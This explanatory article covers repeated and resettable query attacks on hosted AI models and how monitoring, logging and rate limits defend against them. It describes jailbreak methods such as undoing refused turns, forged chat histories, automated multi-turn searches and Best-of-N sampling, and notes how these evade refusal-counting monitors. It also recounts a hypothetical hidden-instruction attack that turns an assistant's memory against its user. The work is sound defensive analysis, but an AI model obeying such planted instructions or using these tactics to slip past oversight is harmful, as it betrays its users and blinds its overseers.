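# Repeated and resettable query attacks on deployed AI models, and how monitoring and rate limits defend against them

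## How people query a deployed model, and what an attacker wants from it

A deployed AI model is a trained model that an organisation has made available for others to use. Some users type questions into a chat website or app, while others write programs that send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. A query is one input and the model's answer to it. Nearly all users have what security researchers call black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the values it computes while producing an answer.

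Repeated-query attacks are possible because someone with black-box access to a model can usually try more than once. A user whose request is refused can send it again or open a new conversation, where the model has no trace of the old one, and a script can do the same thousands of times. Password guessing is the closest older attack, and its standard defenses, a cap on tries and an alarm after a run of failures, have counterparts in AI services. But unlike a wrong password, which fails every time, a request that a model has just refused may succeed a minute later unchanged.

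### From account to log

Each request to a hosted service carries a key or login that identifies an account. On an API, the account often belongs to a company that has built a product on the model, so thousands of end users may share one key. OpenAI recommends but does not require that such companies attach a safety identifier, a stable code for the individual end user, to every request. The identifier lets OpenAI block one user when it might otherwise have to block the whole company.

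Next, the request is usually checked by a classifier, a separate model that decides whether the service should block a request or an answer. The classifier flags, or marks, anything that looks harmful. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, filters both the user's prompt and the model's answer by default, and returns an error when either one exceeds the severity threshold for a category such as violence or self-harm. The model runs between the two filters and is itself trained to refuse certain requests.

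A developer can tell a model's own refusal from a classifier's. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the model's refusal arrives as ordinary text, while a classifier's carries a machine-readable label and can cut an answer off partway through. The label usually names a policy area, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* includes "cyber" and "bio" among these areas.

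Separate input and output filters can miss a harmful answer that looks innocent without its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer as the model generates it, using the whole conversation as context. This classifier took about 50% more compute than the older pair of filters, so Anthropic first screened all traffic with a classifier that needed less compute and passed on only the suspicious part, about 10%. A later version does the first screening with a simple probe of the model's internal activations, which the model has to compute anyway. That version flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. The rate matters to providers because most users are harmless. At that rate, a service with ten million exchanges a day would still get 5,000 flags a day, many of them presumably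 false.

The last step is logging. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, answers and the classifiers' outputs. Some business customers, such as banks and hospitals, cannot accept this, and providers have offered them zero data retention. Under this arrangement, the provider discards the content once it has processed the request, which leaves it very little to review later.

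In 2026 both companies came to see this as a gap for their strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that "some forms of misuse only become detectable across many requests". Since June, when it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers for its most capable models for at least 30 days. OpenAI took another route, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction individually, and previewed a system that searches for patterns across interactions while the content stays on the customer's own storage or under the customer's own encryption keys. Anthropic has since announced something similar in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards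 with our customers*. The two companies differed over who should hold the record, but neither argued that a defender could do without one.

### What carries over from one request to the next

A deployed model's weights do not change between requests. Providers train models separately and then release a new version, and OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. A model that has refused the same person 500 times is therefore the same model at the 501st request as it was at the first.

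A chatbot can refer to what the user wrote a minute ago, in most cases because it receives a transcript of the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the customer's program sends the full conversation again with every turn, and the model reads it from the top. The program also controls what the transcript contains, so earlier answers in it need not have come from Claude. Developers make legitimate use of this, for example to show the model what a good answer looks like.

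A service that works this way is stateless, meaning that it handles each request using only what that request contains. A stateful service also uses a stored record of earlier requests. OpenAI offers developers both, and its Conversations API stores each conversation under an identifier so that a program can resume it days later. Anthropic is testing a short-lived equivalent that expires five minutes after the last request. The difference between stateless and stateful services is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI still charges for the earlier text in a chain of responses as new input each time, and the customer still chooses whether to continue a stored conversation or start an empty one.

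A model may answer each request with no memory of earlier ones while its provider keeps a growing record of the account's activity, and much of the defender's work depends on this difference. For example, OpenAI runs extra safety checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests depending on the account's recent activity, and some versions of its products tell users that their conversations have "multiple flags".

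Answers also vary by chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the service uses these probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The model can therefore refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer the same prompt on the next.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model responds differently to the same harmful request. He sent 876 harmful requests 20 times each to each of four small open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model then classified the responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all fall into the same class. Even at temperature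 zero, which turns off random sampling, 5% to 12% of requests changed class. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judging model.

In these figures, a change from refusal to a heavily hedged partial answer counts as a flip, and most of the instability was on topics where the rules themselves are unclear. In Larsen's breakdown by topic, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and no classifier guarded them, so the study does not establish how likely a plain repeat is to work against a large hosted service. It does show that testing a prompt once can mislead, and that bare repetition works best near the boundary of what a model refuses.

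### What the attacker is after

An attacker's most familiar aim is to get help the model should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon or a working cyberattack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. An input that gets a model to give help it should refuse is called a jailbreak. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field, because an attacker who has found one no longer needs to search.

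If the model is an agent that can send emails or run code, the attacker may instead want it to take a forbidden action. Attackers often try this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, in the hope that the agent follows them against its own user. The attacker may have no account with the provider. Each agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt, and that attempt appears under the victim's account.

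Some attackers want the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider's classifiers, logs or limits. Shah and colleagues point out that they can often also remove its trained refusals with some further training. The obvious way to get the weights is to break into the provider's computers, but the model's answers also leak a little information about the weights.

Others want only to copy the model's behaviour. They collect its answers in bulk and train their own model on them. This is called distillation, and companies also routinely and lawfully use it on their own models. Anthropic runs a classifier for distillation alongside those for biology and for help with building competing models. Its API also has a refusal category for requests for Claude to write out its internal reasoning, which would be valuable training material for a copy.

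These aims produce very different query histories. Someone seeking a dangerous recipe can stop at the first complete answer, and will probably have been refused several times before getting it. Someone copying the model's behaviour needs thousands of good answers, and every question may be harmless. A defence that counts refusals would therefore catch the recipe seeker but could miss the copier entirely.

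### What the defender can do

One defense is to make each attempt less likely to succeed through better training and better classifiers, and progress here has been quick. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. However, OpenAI used its own test set, and attackers can try requests that aren't in it.

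The provider can also limit attempts by capping the number of requests, restricting a dangerous capability to vetted customers, or penalizing failed attempts. Anthropic counts refused requests against the customer's rate limit and also bills for some categories of them.

Finally, the provider can notice a pattern across a series of requests, even if no single request is conclusive. In the process it introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests, and cuts off its access if they continue, usually after seven days.

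In practice these levers affect one another. When OpenAI rates an account as higher risk, it has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from that account, so detecting earlier attempts makes the next one less likely to succeed. OpenAI may also temporarily revoke an organisation's access to certain models when suspicious cybersecurity activity in its traffic passes a threshold, so detection also limits the number of attempts.

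### Hosted models and downloaded ones

All of this assumes that requests pass through the provider's machines. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and the developer cannot count or monitor the attempts.

Larsen's experiment produced 70,080 responses to harmful requests, 17,520 from each model. Because he ran the models himself, no provider could object. On a hosted service, the same experiment would have filled one account's log with thousands of requests for help with crimes, and the provider might well have stopped it early. For a downloaded model, only the first lever remains, and it is weak because the user can retrain the model. The developer also cannot recall the weights after publishing them.

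An open-weight model hosted by a company is an intermediate case. The company can limit and monitor queries on its own servers, but customers can avoid those controls by downloading the model and running it elsewhere. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could avoid them in the same way, which is why providers try to protect the weights even from attackers who have not yet asked the model for anything harmful.

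### Strength against number

Defenses for hosted models all draw on limited money and limited patience from users, so a defender has to know which one to improve next. Cunningham and colleagues give a rough idea of how many queries it takes to find a serious weakness. They paid red-teamers, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, to look for jailbreaks that would get the model to answer most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in substantial detail. The red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair of filters (about one in 53,000) and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (one in 113,000).

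This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a count of only two, and because people who learn from their failures do not succeed at a constant rate. Taken at face value, the improvement is a factor of about two, which an attacker could offset by sending twice as many queries. No single jailbreak from the bounty programme answered all the questions at close to full detail, but experts using automated tools outside the programme eventually found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, which needs less compute. However, 100,000 queries about weapons are hard to hide from an operator who keeps and reads logs. A refusal that fails once in 100,000 tries may therefore be enough for a service that notices the first hundred, but not for one that judges each request in isolation.

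## Work out what a reset gives the attacker

How hard it is to make 100,000 queries depends partly on whether each failure makes the next attempt harder. A bank clerk who has turned a caller down three times will listen to the fourth story more carefully, and may warn colleagues. But an attacker can usually undo the effect of a failure on a deployed model with a reset, such as opening a new conversation, which returns the model to an earlier state.

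A reset gives the attacker a new random sample from the model. It also lets the attacker undo a refused turn and continue from the one before it, or compare two inputs that differ in one detail to see which works better. The model has no record of earlier attempts, so they don't make it more likely to refuse the next one. Because every copy of a deployed model has the same weights, an attacker who finds an input that works can reuse it on all of them until the provider patches the weakness.

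A fresh draw helps the attacker because each independent attempt is another chance to succeed. The other advantages of a reset depend more on how the service handles conversations, and a defender can remove some of them.

### Who holds the transcript

Most providers run stateless services and leave the conversation history with the customer, according to Microsoft's post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025). The paper behind that post, which has the same title (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), says providers chose this design because it is efficient and scales well.

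It also means that the customer can edit the conversation history. If a program deletes the last exchange and sends the rest, the model receives the same input as if that exchange had never happened. The customer can also insert invented answers, and Russinovich and Salem found that a false history could mislead nearly all the models they tested. Anthropic has since blocked "prefills" in its models after Claude 4.5. A prefill is the first words of the coming answer, written by the customer for the model to continue. These models still accept invented earlier answers.

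ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot keep the history on the server, which Microsoft says protects them against invented answers. This does not prevent resets. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tested several chat services by hand for *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, and took back refused questions with the edit feature that ChatGPT and Gemini offered to everyone. When the history is on the server, though, an edit passes through the provider's software, which can keep a copy of the abandoned branch.

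Russinovich and Salem suggest that the provider either store conversation histories itself, which is expensive at scale, or attach a cryptographic signature to each history and reject any that someone has altered. A signature proves that a history is genuine but not that it is the latest one, so an attacker could save the signed history from before a refusal and send it again. To catch this, the provider has to store something about the conversation, even if only the number of its most recent turn.

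A ban on going back would annoy many harmless users. People regenerate poor answers, and developers trim long conversations to save money. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) goes further and proposes editable history as a feature, because old material gets in the way when a user's aims change. Providers will probably do better to allow edits and record them.

### What it is worth to undo one refusal

Suppose an attacker needs a model to accept five messages in a row, each building on the last, and the model accepts each one half the time. If a single refusal ends the attempt for good, the attacker succeeds with probability (1/2)^5, which is 1/32, or about 3%.

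If the attacker can start a new conversation after each refusal, it will take 32 conversations on average to complete one without a refusal. Most of them are short, because half end at the first message and another quarter at the second. The average length is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 queries, or about 1.94, so the attacker needs 62 queries on average.

If the attacker can undo a refused message without losing the accepted ones, each step takes two queries on average, so all five take 10.

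The same calculation for other acceptance rates shows how much the undo changes the value of a stricter model:

| Chance that the model accepts each message | Success with no second chance | Average queries, restarting after each refusal | Average queries, undoing only the refused message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 10 | 6 |
| 50% | 3% | 62 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.03% | 3,905 | 25 |

When the provider cuts the acceptance rate from 50% to 20%, an attacker who has to restart needs 63 times as many queries, compared with 2.5 times as many for an attacker who can undo. Longer conversations also widen the gap. With ten steps at 50% acceptance, restarting takes 2,046 queries on average and undoing takes 20.

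Undoing also leaves fewer traces. If each step has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who restarts collects 31 refusals on average before succeeding, while one who undoes collects five. An alarm that goes off at the tenth refusal would usually catch the first attacker and miss the second.

These figures assume that all five steps are equally hard and that a step is as likely to succeed on the tenth try as on the first. In real conversations, the last request is typically the most harmful, and a good attacker rewords each failed request. But the reason for the gap does not depend on the exact numbers. An attacker who undoes a failed step keeps the earlier successes, while one who restarts has to get through every step again.

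### A target with no suspicion

The attacker could also continue the conversation after a refusal. This usually works badly, because the model's input then includes its own refusal. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) measured this with automated conversations in several languages against six models. After five turns, the attacks had succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.64% of those in which the model had refused the opening message. These averages imply a success rate of roughly 74% in the remaining conversations.

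Undoing the refusal would not recover the whole difference, because models are more likely to refuse the most harmful requests at the outset, and those requests would have been harder to get through anyway. The comparison therefore gives only an upper limit on how much a visible refusal helps the defender.

More recent models vary in how they react to a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often nine models complied with a modest request when it came first and when it followed a larger request, on an unrelated topic, that the model had refused. The earlier refusal lowered compliance on seven models but raised it on two, both large versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. An earlier harmless, related question that the model had answered lowered compliance on all nine, so some of the apparent wariness may come from having any earlier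 turn. When the refused request was a larger version of the modest one, every model complied more often than it did after the unrelated refusal or the harmless question.

A refusal is thus an unreliable defense even when it stays in the transcript, and a reset removes it. For the service to respond more cautiously after a series of failed attempts, it needs something outside the transcript, such as a monitor that keeps a record of them.

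### Searching with a one-sided memory

By 2024, researchers had built programs that used resets systematically. The programs described here targeted models that are now old, so their success rates are out of date, but later attacks have the same structure.

Crescendo, the method that Russinovich and colleagues introduced, approaches a forbidden goal over several turns. In the automated version, an attacking model writes each message and a judging model decides whether the target has refused. After a refusal, the program deletes the exchange from the target's history and tries again with different wording, up to ten times in a run. It keeps the refused message in its own log, marked as refused, so the attacker can use earlier failures that are no longer in the target's history. In the manual tests, the researchers had to restart the conversation when an interface had no edit feature, which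 is the case that takes more queries in the five-step example.

Anyone who later reads the surviving conversation will not see the refusals. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of how to recognise adversarial conversations from their shape, ran Crescendo with up to two backtracks per attack and analysed only the path that remained. A provider that reviews only finished transcripts would also miss the deleted turns, unless it logged requests as they arrived.

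Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) explores many lines of attack in parallel. In each round, an attacking model writes several variations of the most promising prompts so far. An evaluating model discards the ones that look unlikely to work, and the program sends the rest to the target. The evaluating model then scores the target's answers and keeps the best prompts for the next round.

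Mehrotra and colleagues removed each part of the program to test what it contributed. Without branching, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the program needed nearly twice as many queries to the target. Against GPT-4, the full method succeeded on 90% of its goals, with an average of 28.8 queries to the target per goal. A defender who logged only those queries would have seen only part of the search, because the program never sends the prompts it prunes to the target.

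These programs differ in how much they depend on having many chances. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn methods against four models, first with up to 50 interactions and then with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Under the tighter limits, the success rates of three methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. Chain of Attack, for example, dropped from 81% to 46% against GPT-5. Crescendo hardly changed, with results ranging from three points lower to five points higher.

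This fits the calculation for undos, because Crescendo uses its queries to repair one step at a time, and the tighter budget still allowed that. Zhang and colleagues did not test a service that forbids retries within a conversation, so their result supports a cap on restarts against some attackers but gives little evidence about a cap on undos. They also found that repeated random runs of Crescendo's single strategy eventually did about as well as a method that planned a new strategy for each run, so an attacker does not always need many strategies.

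### Comparing two inputs

A reset also lets the attacker experiment on the model. The attacker can repeatedly run two versions of a conversation that differ by one sentence, and if one version succeeds far more often, that sentence is probably the reason. The attacker can't do this with a person, who would remember the first version when asked the second.

Russinovich and colleagues did this with Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, and the mild goal of getting it to write a paragraph containing a swear word. With two lead-in questions before the final request, the model's estimated chance of complying was 99.9%. Without the first of those questions, it was 17.3%. With both questions but a slightly reworded final request, it was under 1%.

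They could read these probabilities directly from the model. Someone with black-box access has to estimate them from answers, and the number of queries needed depends on the size of the difference. A handful of queries will separate 99.9% from 1%, but telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one with the usual statistical confidence takes nearly 400 queries for each version. An attacker who carefully optimises a prompt therefore tends to send long runs of nearly identical requests, which are easy to recognise if the provider compares requests with one another. The provider's own testers can use the same method, without needing to hide, to find out whether a new filter changed the results.

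### Reusing a success

Attackers can reuse what this search finds. If an attacker sends 10,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak and a thousand people then use it, the search averages ten queries per user. Those users may each send only one or two suspicious requests, and their accounts will have no history of failed attempts.

Mehrotra and colleagues found that some prompts developed against one model also worked on others, at rates similar to those of earlier methods. The providers of those other models may therefore face a finished attack without having had any chance to observe the search for it.

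Shared weights also help the defender, because a hosted provider can fix every copy at once. Russinovich and colleagues reported that earlier studies had found most publicly posted jailbreaks already patched, though some still worked. They also noted that input filters can block a known jailbreak when its text is recognisable, but that an attack made of ordinary-looking questions is harder to filter even after it is discovered. The damage from a reusable jailbreak depends on how long the provider takes to notice and fix it, so a defender should measure that time as well as the number of queries needed to find it.

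### Two precedents from security

Cryptographers studied resets long before chatbots existed. In *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (2000), Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues asked what happens to a zero-knowledge proof when an attacker can restart the device that gives it. Such a proof lets a device such as a smart card convince a verifier that a statement is true (for example, that the card holds a secret) without revealing anything else.

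In a classic example, the card publishes two numbers, n and z. Its secret is a number x whose square leaves the remainder z when divided by n. If n is large and hard to factor, nobody can work out x from z in a reasonable time. In each round:

1. The card picks a random number r and sends the remainder of r² after division by n.
2. The verifier asks for either r or the product xr.
3. The card returns the one that the verifier chose, again as a remainder.

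An impostor without x can prepare for one of the two questions but not both, so it fails each round half the time. Its chance of passing all 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The honest card reveals nothing about x, because either answer alone looks like a random number and the card picks a new r for every round.

A reset lets the attacker recover x. The attacker lets the card send r², asks for r, returns the card to the moment before the question, and asks for xr. Dividing the second answer by the first gives x. For example, if n is 77, x is 20 and r is 9, the card answers 9 the first time and 26 the second, since 20 × 9 is 180, which leaves 26 when divided by 77. Dividing 26 by 9 in the same arithmetic gives 20. Canetti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could reset ordinary smart cards by disconnecting the power, and that no zero-knowledge protocol known at the time was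 secure against this. They then constructed protocols that were secure against resets.

*Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) extended the idea to proofs of identity. In its mathematical model, a reset is the ability to send the device any valid beginning of a conversation and receive its next message. A stateless chat API gives every customer that ability as an ordinary feature.

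A reset smart card reuses its old random choices, while a chat model normally makes new ones. In one remedy from Bellare and colleagues, the card identifies itself with digital signatures that use no randomness or stored state. The same question then always gets the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing from a reset. Language models have no good equivalent. Larsen found some variation in answers even with random sampling switched off, and an attacker can always change the question.

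The other precedent is closer to rate limits. The iPhone 5c combined its owner's passcode with a key built into the main chip, so an attacker had to make every guess on the phone itself, much as a black-box attacker has to go through the provider's API. After several wrong guesses the phone imposed delays that grew to an hour, and the owner could set it to erase everything after ten. But the phone kept its record of those guesses in a separate memory chip.

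In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, Skorobogatov (2016) removed the NAND chip from an iPhone 5c, copied it, and wrote the copy back after every six guesses. The phone then behaved as though nobody had guessed yet. Each cycle took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 40 hours. Preparing clones of the chip in advance could cut this to about 20 hours. The parts cost less than $100.

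In devices first released since autumn 2020, Apple moved the counter to a separate secure component that accepts commands only through an encrypted, authenticated link, according to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*. The component raises the count before it checks a passcode, so cutting the power during the check should not give the attacker another guess. When the count passes the limit, the component erases the protected data. Apple's secure processor originally checked only that data in memory was genuine, so an attacker could replace the data with an older genuine version, a weakness that remains in signed chat histories. Starting with the A11 chip, the processor also checks for this replacement.

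An AI service should store its counter where the attacker cannot reset it. If the service counts refusals by reading the transcript, the customer can delete them, and if it counts them per conversation, the customer can open a new one. Neither method resets a count kept in the provider's account records. Opening a new account does, so the strength of that count depends on how much effort or money a new account takes and on whether the provider can link it to the old one. The provider should also follow Apple's order and record the attempt before releasing the answer, so that the attempt still counts if the connection drops.

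### Where resets stop working

A reset affects only the model. If an agent has sent an email, moved money or deleted a file, opening a new conversation does not reverse the action. A failed attempt may also leave an odd message in someone's inbox or an entry in a bank's log, so the next attempt takes place under different conditions. An attacker who builds a private copy of the victim's systems can restore it as often as necessary, but the copy may differ from the real systems in ways that matter to the attack.

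Long-term memory also makes a new conversation less of a fresh start. Microsoft notes that Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and other assistants now save preferences, project details and standing instructions across conversations. Material saved from an attacker's earlier attempts could therefore affect later ones, unless the attacker clears it or uses another account.

Memory can also make the effects of a single successful attack last. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who opens a shared document containing hidden instructions. The assistant does nothing at the time. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant alters its memory so that the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule. Starting a new chat would not fix this, so the defender has to inspect and repair the memory.

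This case also shows why prompt injection gives the attacker less control over retries. The attacker can plant the text but cannot make the assistant read it. If the victim opens the document once, the attacker gets one attempt. If 50 colleagues open it, the attacker may get 50, but cannot choose when they happen. A failed attempt may send nothing back, so the attacker cannot tell whether the assistant ignored the instructions or never saw them. This makes improving the text by trial and error much harder on the victim than in a chat window. The attacker can still rehearse on a similar agent, with as many resets as the budget allows. If that agent runs on a hosted model, the rehearsals will appear in the provider's logs under the attacker's account, possibly weeks before the victim opens the document.

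## Estimate how success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker who gets 50 attempts, whether through resets or because 50 colleagues open the same document, rarely has 50 times the chance of success of one who gets a single attempt. How much the extra attempts help depends on how likely each one is to succeed and how much that likelihood varies between the attacker's possible goals. A defender who knows both can use a test with 100 attempts to estimate what 1,000 would achieve, though the estimate can be far too high or far too low.

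### The formula for equal attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a success probability p of 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 1,000 make success almost certain. When the number of attempts k is much smaller than 1/p, the chance is close to k times p.

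Testers usually report results for a set of targets. A target is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular harmful request or a particular forbidden action by an agent. The attack success rate at k is the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. At one attempt, this rate is the average of p over the targets. Putting that average into the formula usually overestimates the rate for more than one attempt, often by a wide margin.

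### The Claude Opus 4.5 figures

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published the results of a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reports from the chart that the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but these figures still make a useful worked example.

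The attacks came from a public competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the organisers kept 4,700 of the best as a benchmark. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. An "attempt" in the system card's figures therefore uses an attack that had already worked, and an ordinary attacker's first try would presumably do worse.

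If every target had a p of 4.7%, the formula would give a success rate of 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The ten-attempt figure is only a little above the measured rate, but the 100-attempt figure is much too high, because 37% of the targets withstood 100 strong attacks and the formula implies that less than 1% would.

The most likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts, so later attempts only add successes on the harder ones. Suppose half the targets have a p of 9% and the other half 0.4%. The average is still 4.7%, but the success rate is 32% at ten attempts and 67% at 100, close to the measurements.

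An experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the spread of successes across targets matters. It tested two defenses on a small open-weight model, with 100 attempts on each of 100 targets. The first defense stopped 99.8% of attempts and the second stopped 95.6%, so the second let through about 22 times as many. But at least one attempt succeeded on 12 targets under the first defense and on ten under the second. The second defense's failures must have been concentrated, with roughly 44% of attempts succeeding on those ten targets, compared with fewer than 2% on the first defense's 12. A defender who compared only the averages would have strongly preferred the first defense, even though an attacker with 100 attempts per target would have broken about as many targets under either.

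### From varying difficulty to a power law

To predict the whole curve, one needs an assumption about how p varies across targets. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The density at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

When α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, which means that many targets are very hard.

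The failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only changes its second exponent, from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral keeps the same form and has a known solution:

average failure = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+k) / Γ(α+β+k)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The first bracket does not depend on k. For large k the second is very close to k^(−α), so

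average failure ≈ C × k^(−α)

where C is a constant. This is a power law. The simplest case is α = β = 1, where p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The failure rate is then exactly 1/(k + 1), or 1/11 after ten attempts and 1/101 after 100.

For a single target, each extra attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same percentage. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that chance by the same percentage.

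### Reading an exponent off the figures

Between 10 and 100 attempts, the attack failure rate against Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4% to 37.0%, a factor of 1.79. Since log₁₀(1.79) is about 0.25, failure fell roughly as k^(−0.25), where k is the number of attempts. If that trend continued, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts would be 20.6%, for a success rate of about 79%. On the same curve, an attacker would need about 260,000 attempts to succeed on 95% of targets, compared with 63 if all targets were equally hard.

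The 79% is only an illustration. Two points always fit a power law, and the third point does not lie on this one: extended back to a single attempt, the curve gives a failure rate of 119%. Other assumptions fit the three measurements about as well and disagree widely about the next step:

| Assumption about the targets | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
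| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not reported |
| All have p = 4.7% | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Half have p = 9%, half 0.4% | 4.7% | 32% | 67% | 99% |
| Beta distribution matched to the first and last figures | 4.7% | 28% | 63% | 84% |
| Power law through the last two figures | impossible | 33.6% | 63.0% | 79% |
| 37% can never fall, the rest have p = 7.5% | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |

The estimates for 1,000 attempts range from 63% to 99%, excluding the one that assumes equal difficulty, an assumption that clearly fails. To choose between the assumptions behind these estimates, a tester needs the number of successes on each target, which the published chart does not give. The published benchmark contains only about 107 attacks per scenario, so 1,000 different attempts would require attacks that are not in it.

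### Ten thousand attempts in 2024

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of how success grows with the number of attempts, though the models it tested are now obsolete. It tested 159 harmful requests, sending each model up to 10,000 versions of each request with small random changes to the text. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered attempt at each request succeeded on only 0.6% against Sonnet.

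The attacker achieved most of this with far fewer than 10,000 attempts. A hundred attempts gave a success rate of 41% on Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. With 500 attempts per request, randomly varied versions succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as plain repeats on three leading models. A successful version worked only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent it again, but that was still a much higher p than the attacker had on that request before finding it.

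Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with the curve

−log(success rate) = a × k^(−b)

When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the failure rate, so this power law is almost the same as the one from the Beta distribution. For Sonnet, the left side fell from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, which makes b about 0.28. The curve through those two points gives a success rate of 75% at 6,000 attempts, and the measured rate was about 74%.

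They also used the fit to forecast the final success rates, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio, from only the first 1,000 attempts. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best.

### Why the hardest targets decide the curve

The power law was puzzling at first, because (1 − p)^k falls exponentially and there is no obvious reason for an average of exponentials to behave differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, plotted each request in the Best-of-N data separately and found that each one did follow an exponential. The same was true when small language models made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, so the effect is not limited to jailbreaks.

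After k attempts, an attacker has succeeded against almost all targets whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/k, and almost none whose p is well below it. The failure rate after 1,000 attempts is therefore roughly the share of targets with p below 1 in 1,000. If that share shrinks by the same factor each time the threshold drops tenfold, the failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts.

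Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, failure falls as k^(−b) for large k. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b implies a density of that form. The Beta distribution is one of several with such a density.

The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was an exception, with failure falling faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded at least once within the 10,000 attempts, so the set had no tail of extremely hard requests to slow the decline.

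In most of the real data sets, the highest p was far below 100%, often around 1% or 10%, so Schaeffer and colleagues had to add a third parameter to the Beta distribution to set the maximum. This may be why the plain Beta distribution misses the Opus 4.5 figure at ten attempts by about six points.

The curve at large k is hard for a defender to estimate because it depends almost entirely on the hardest targets, and a small test records few or no successes on those.

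### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

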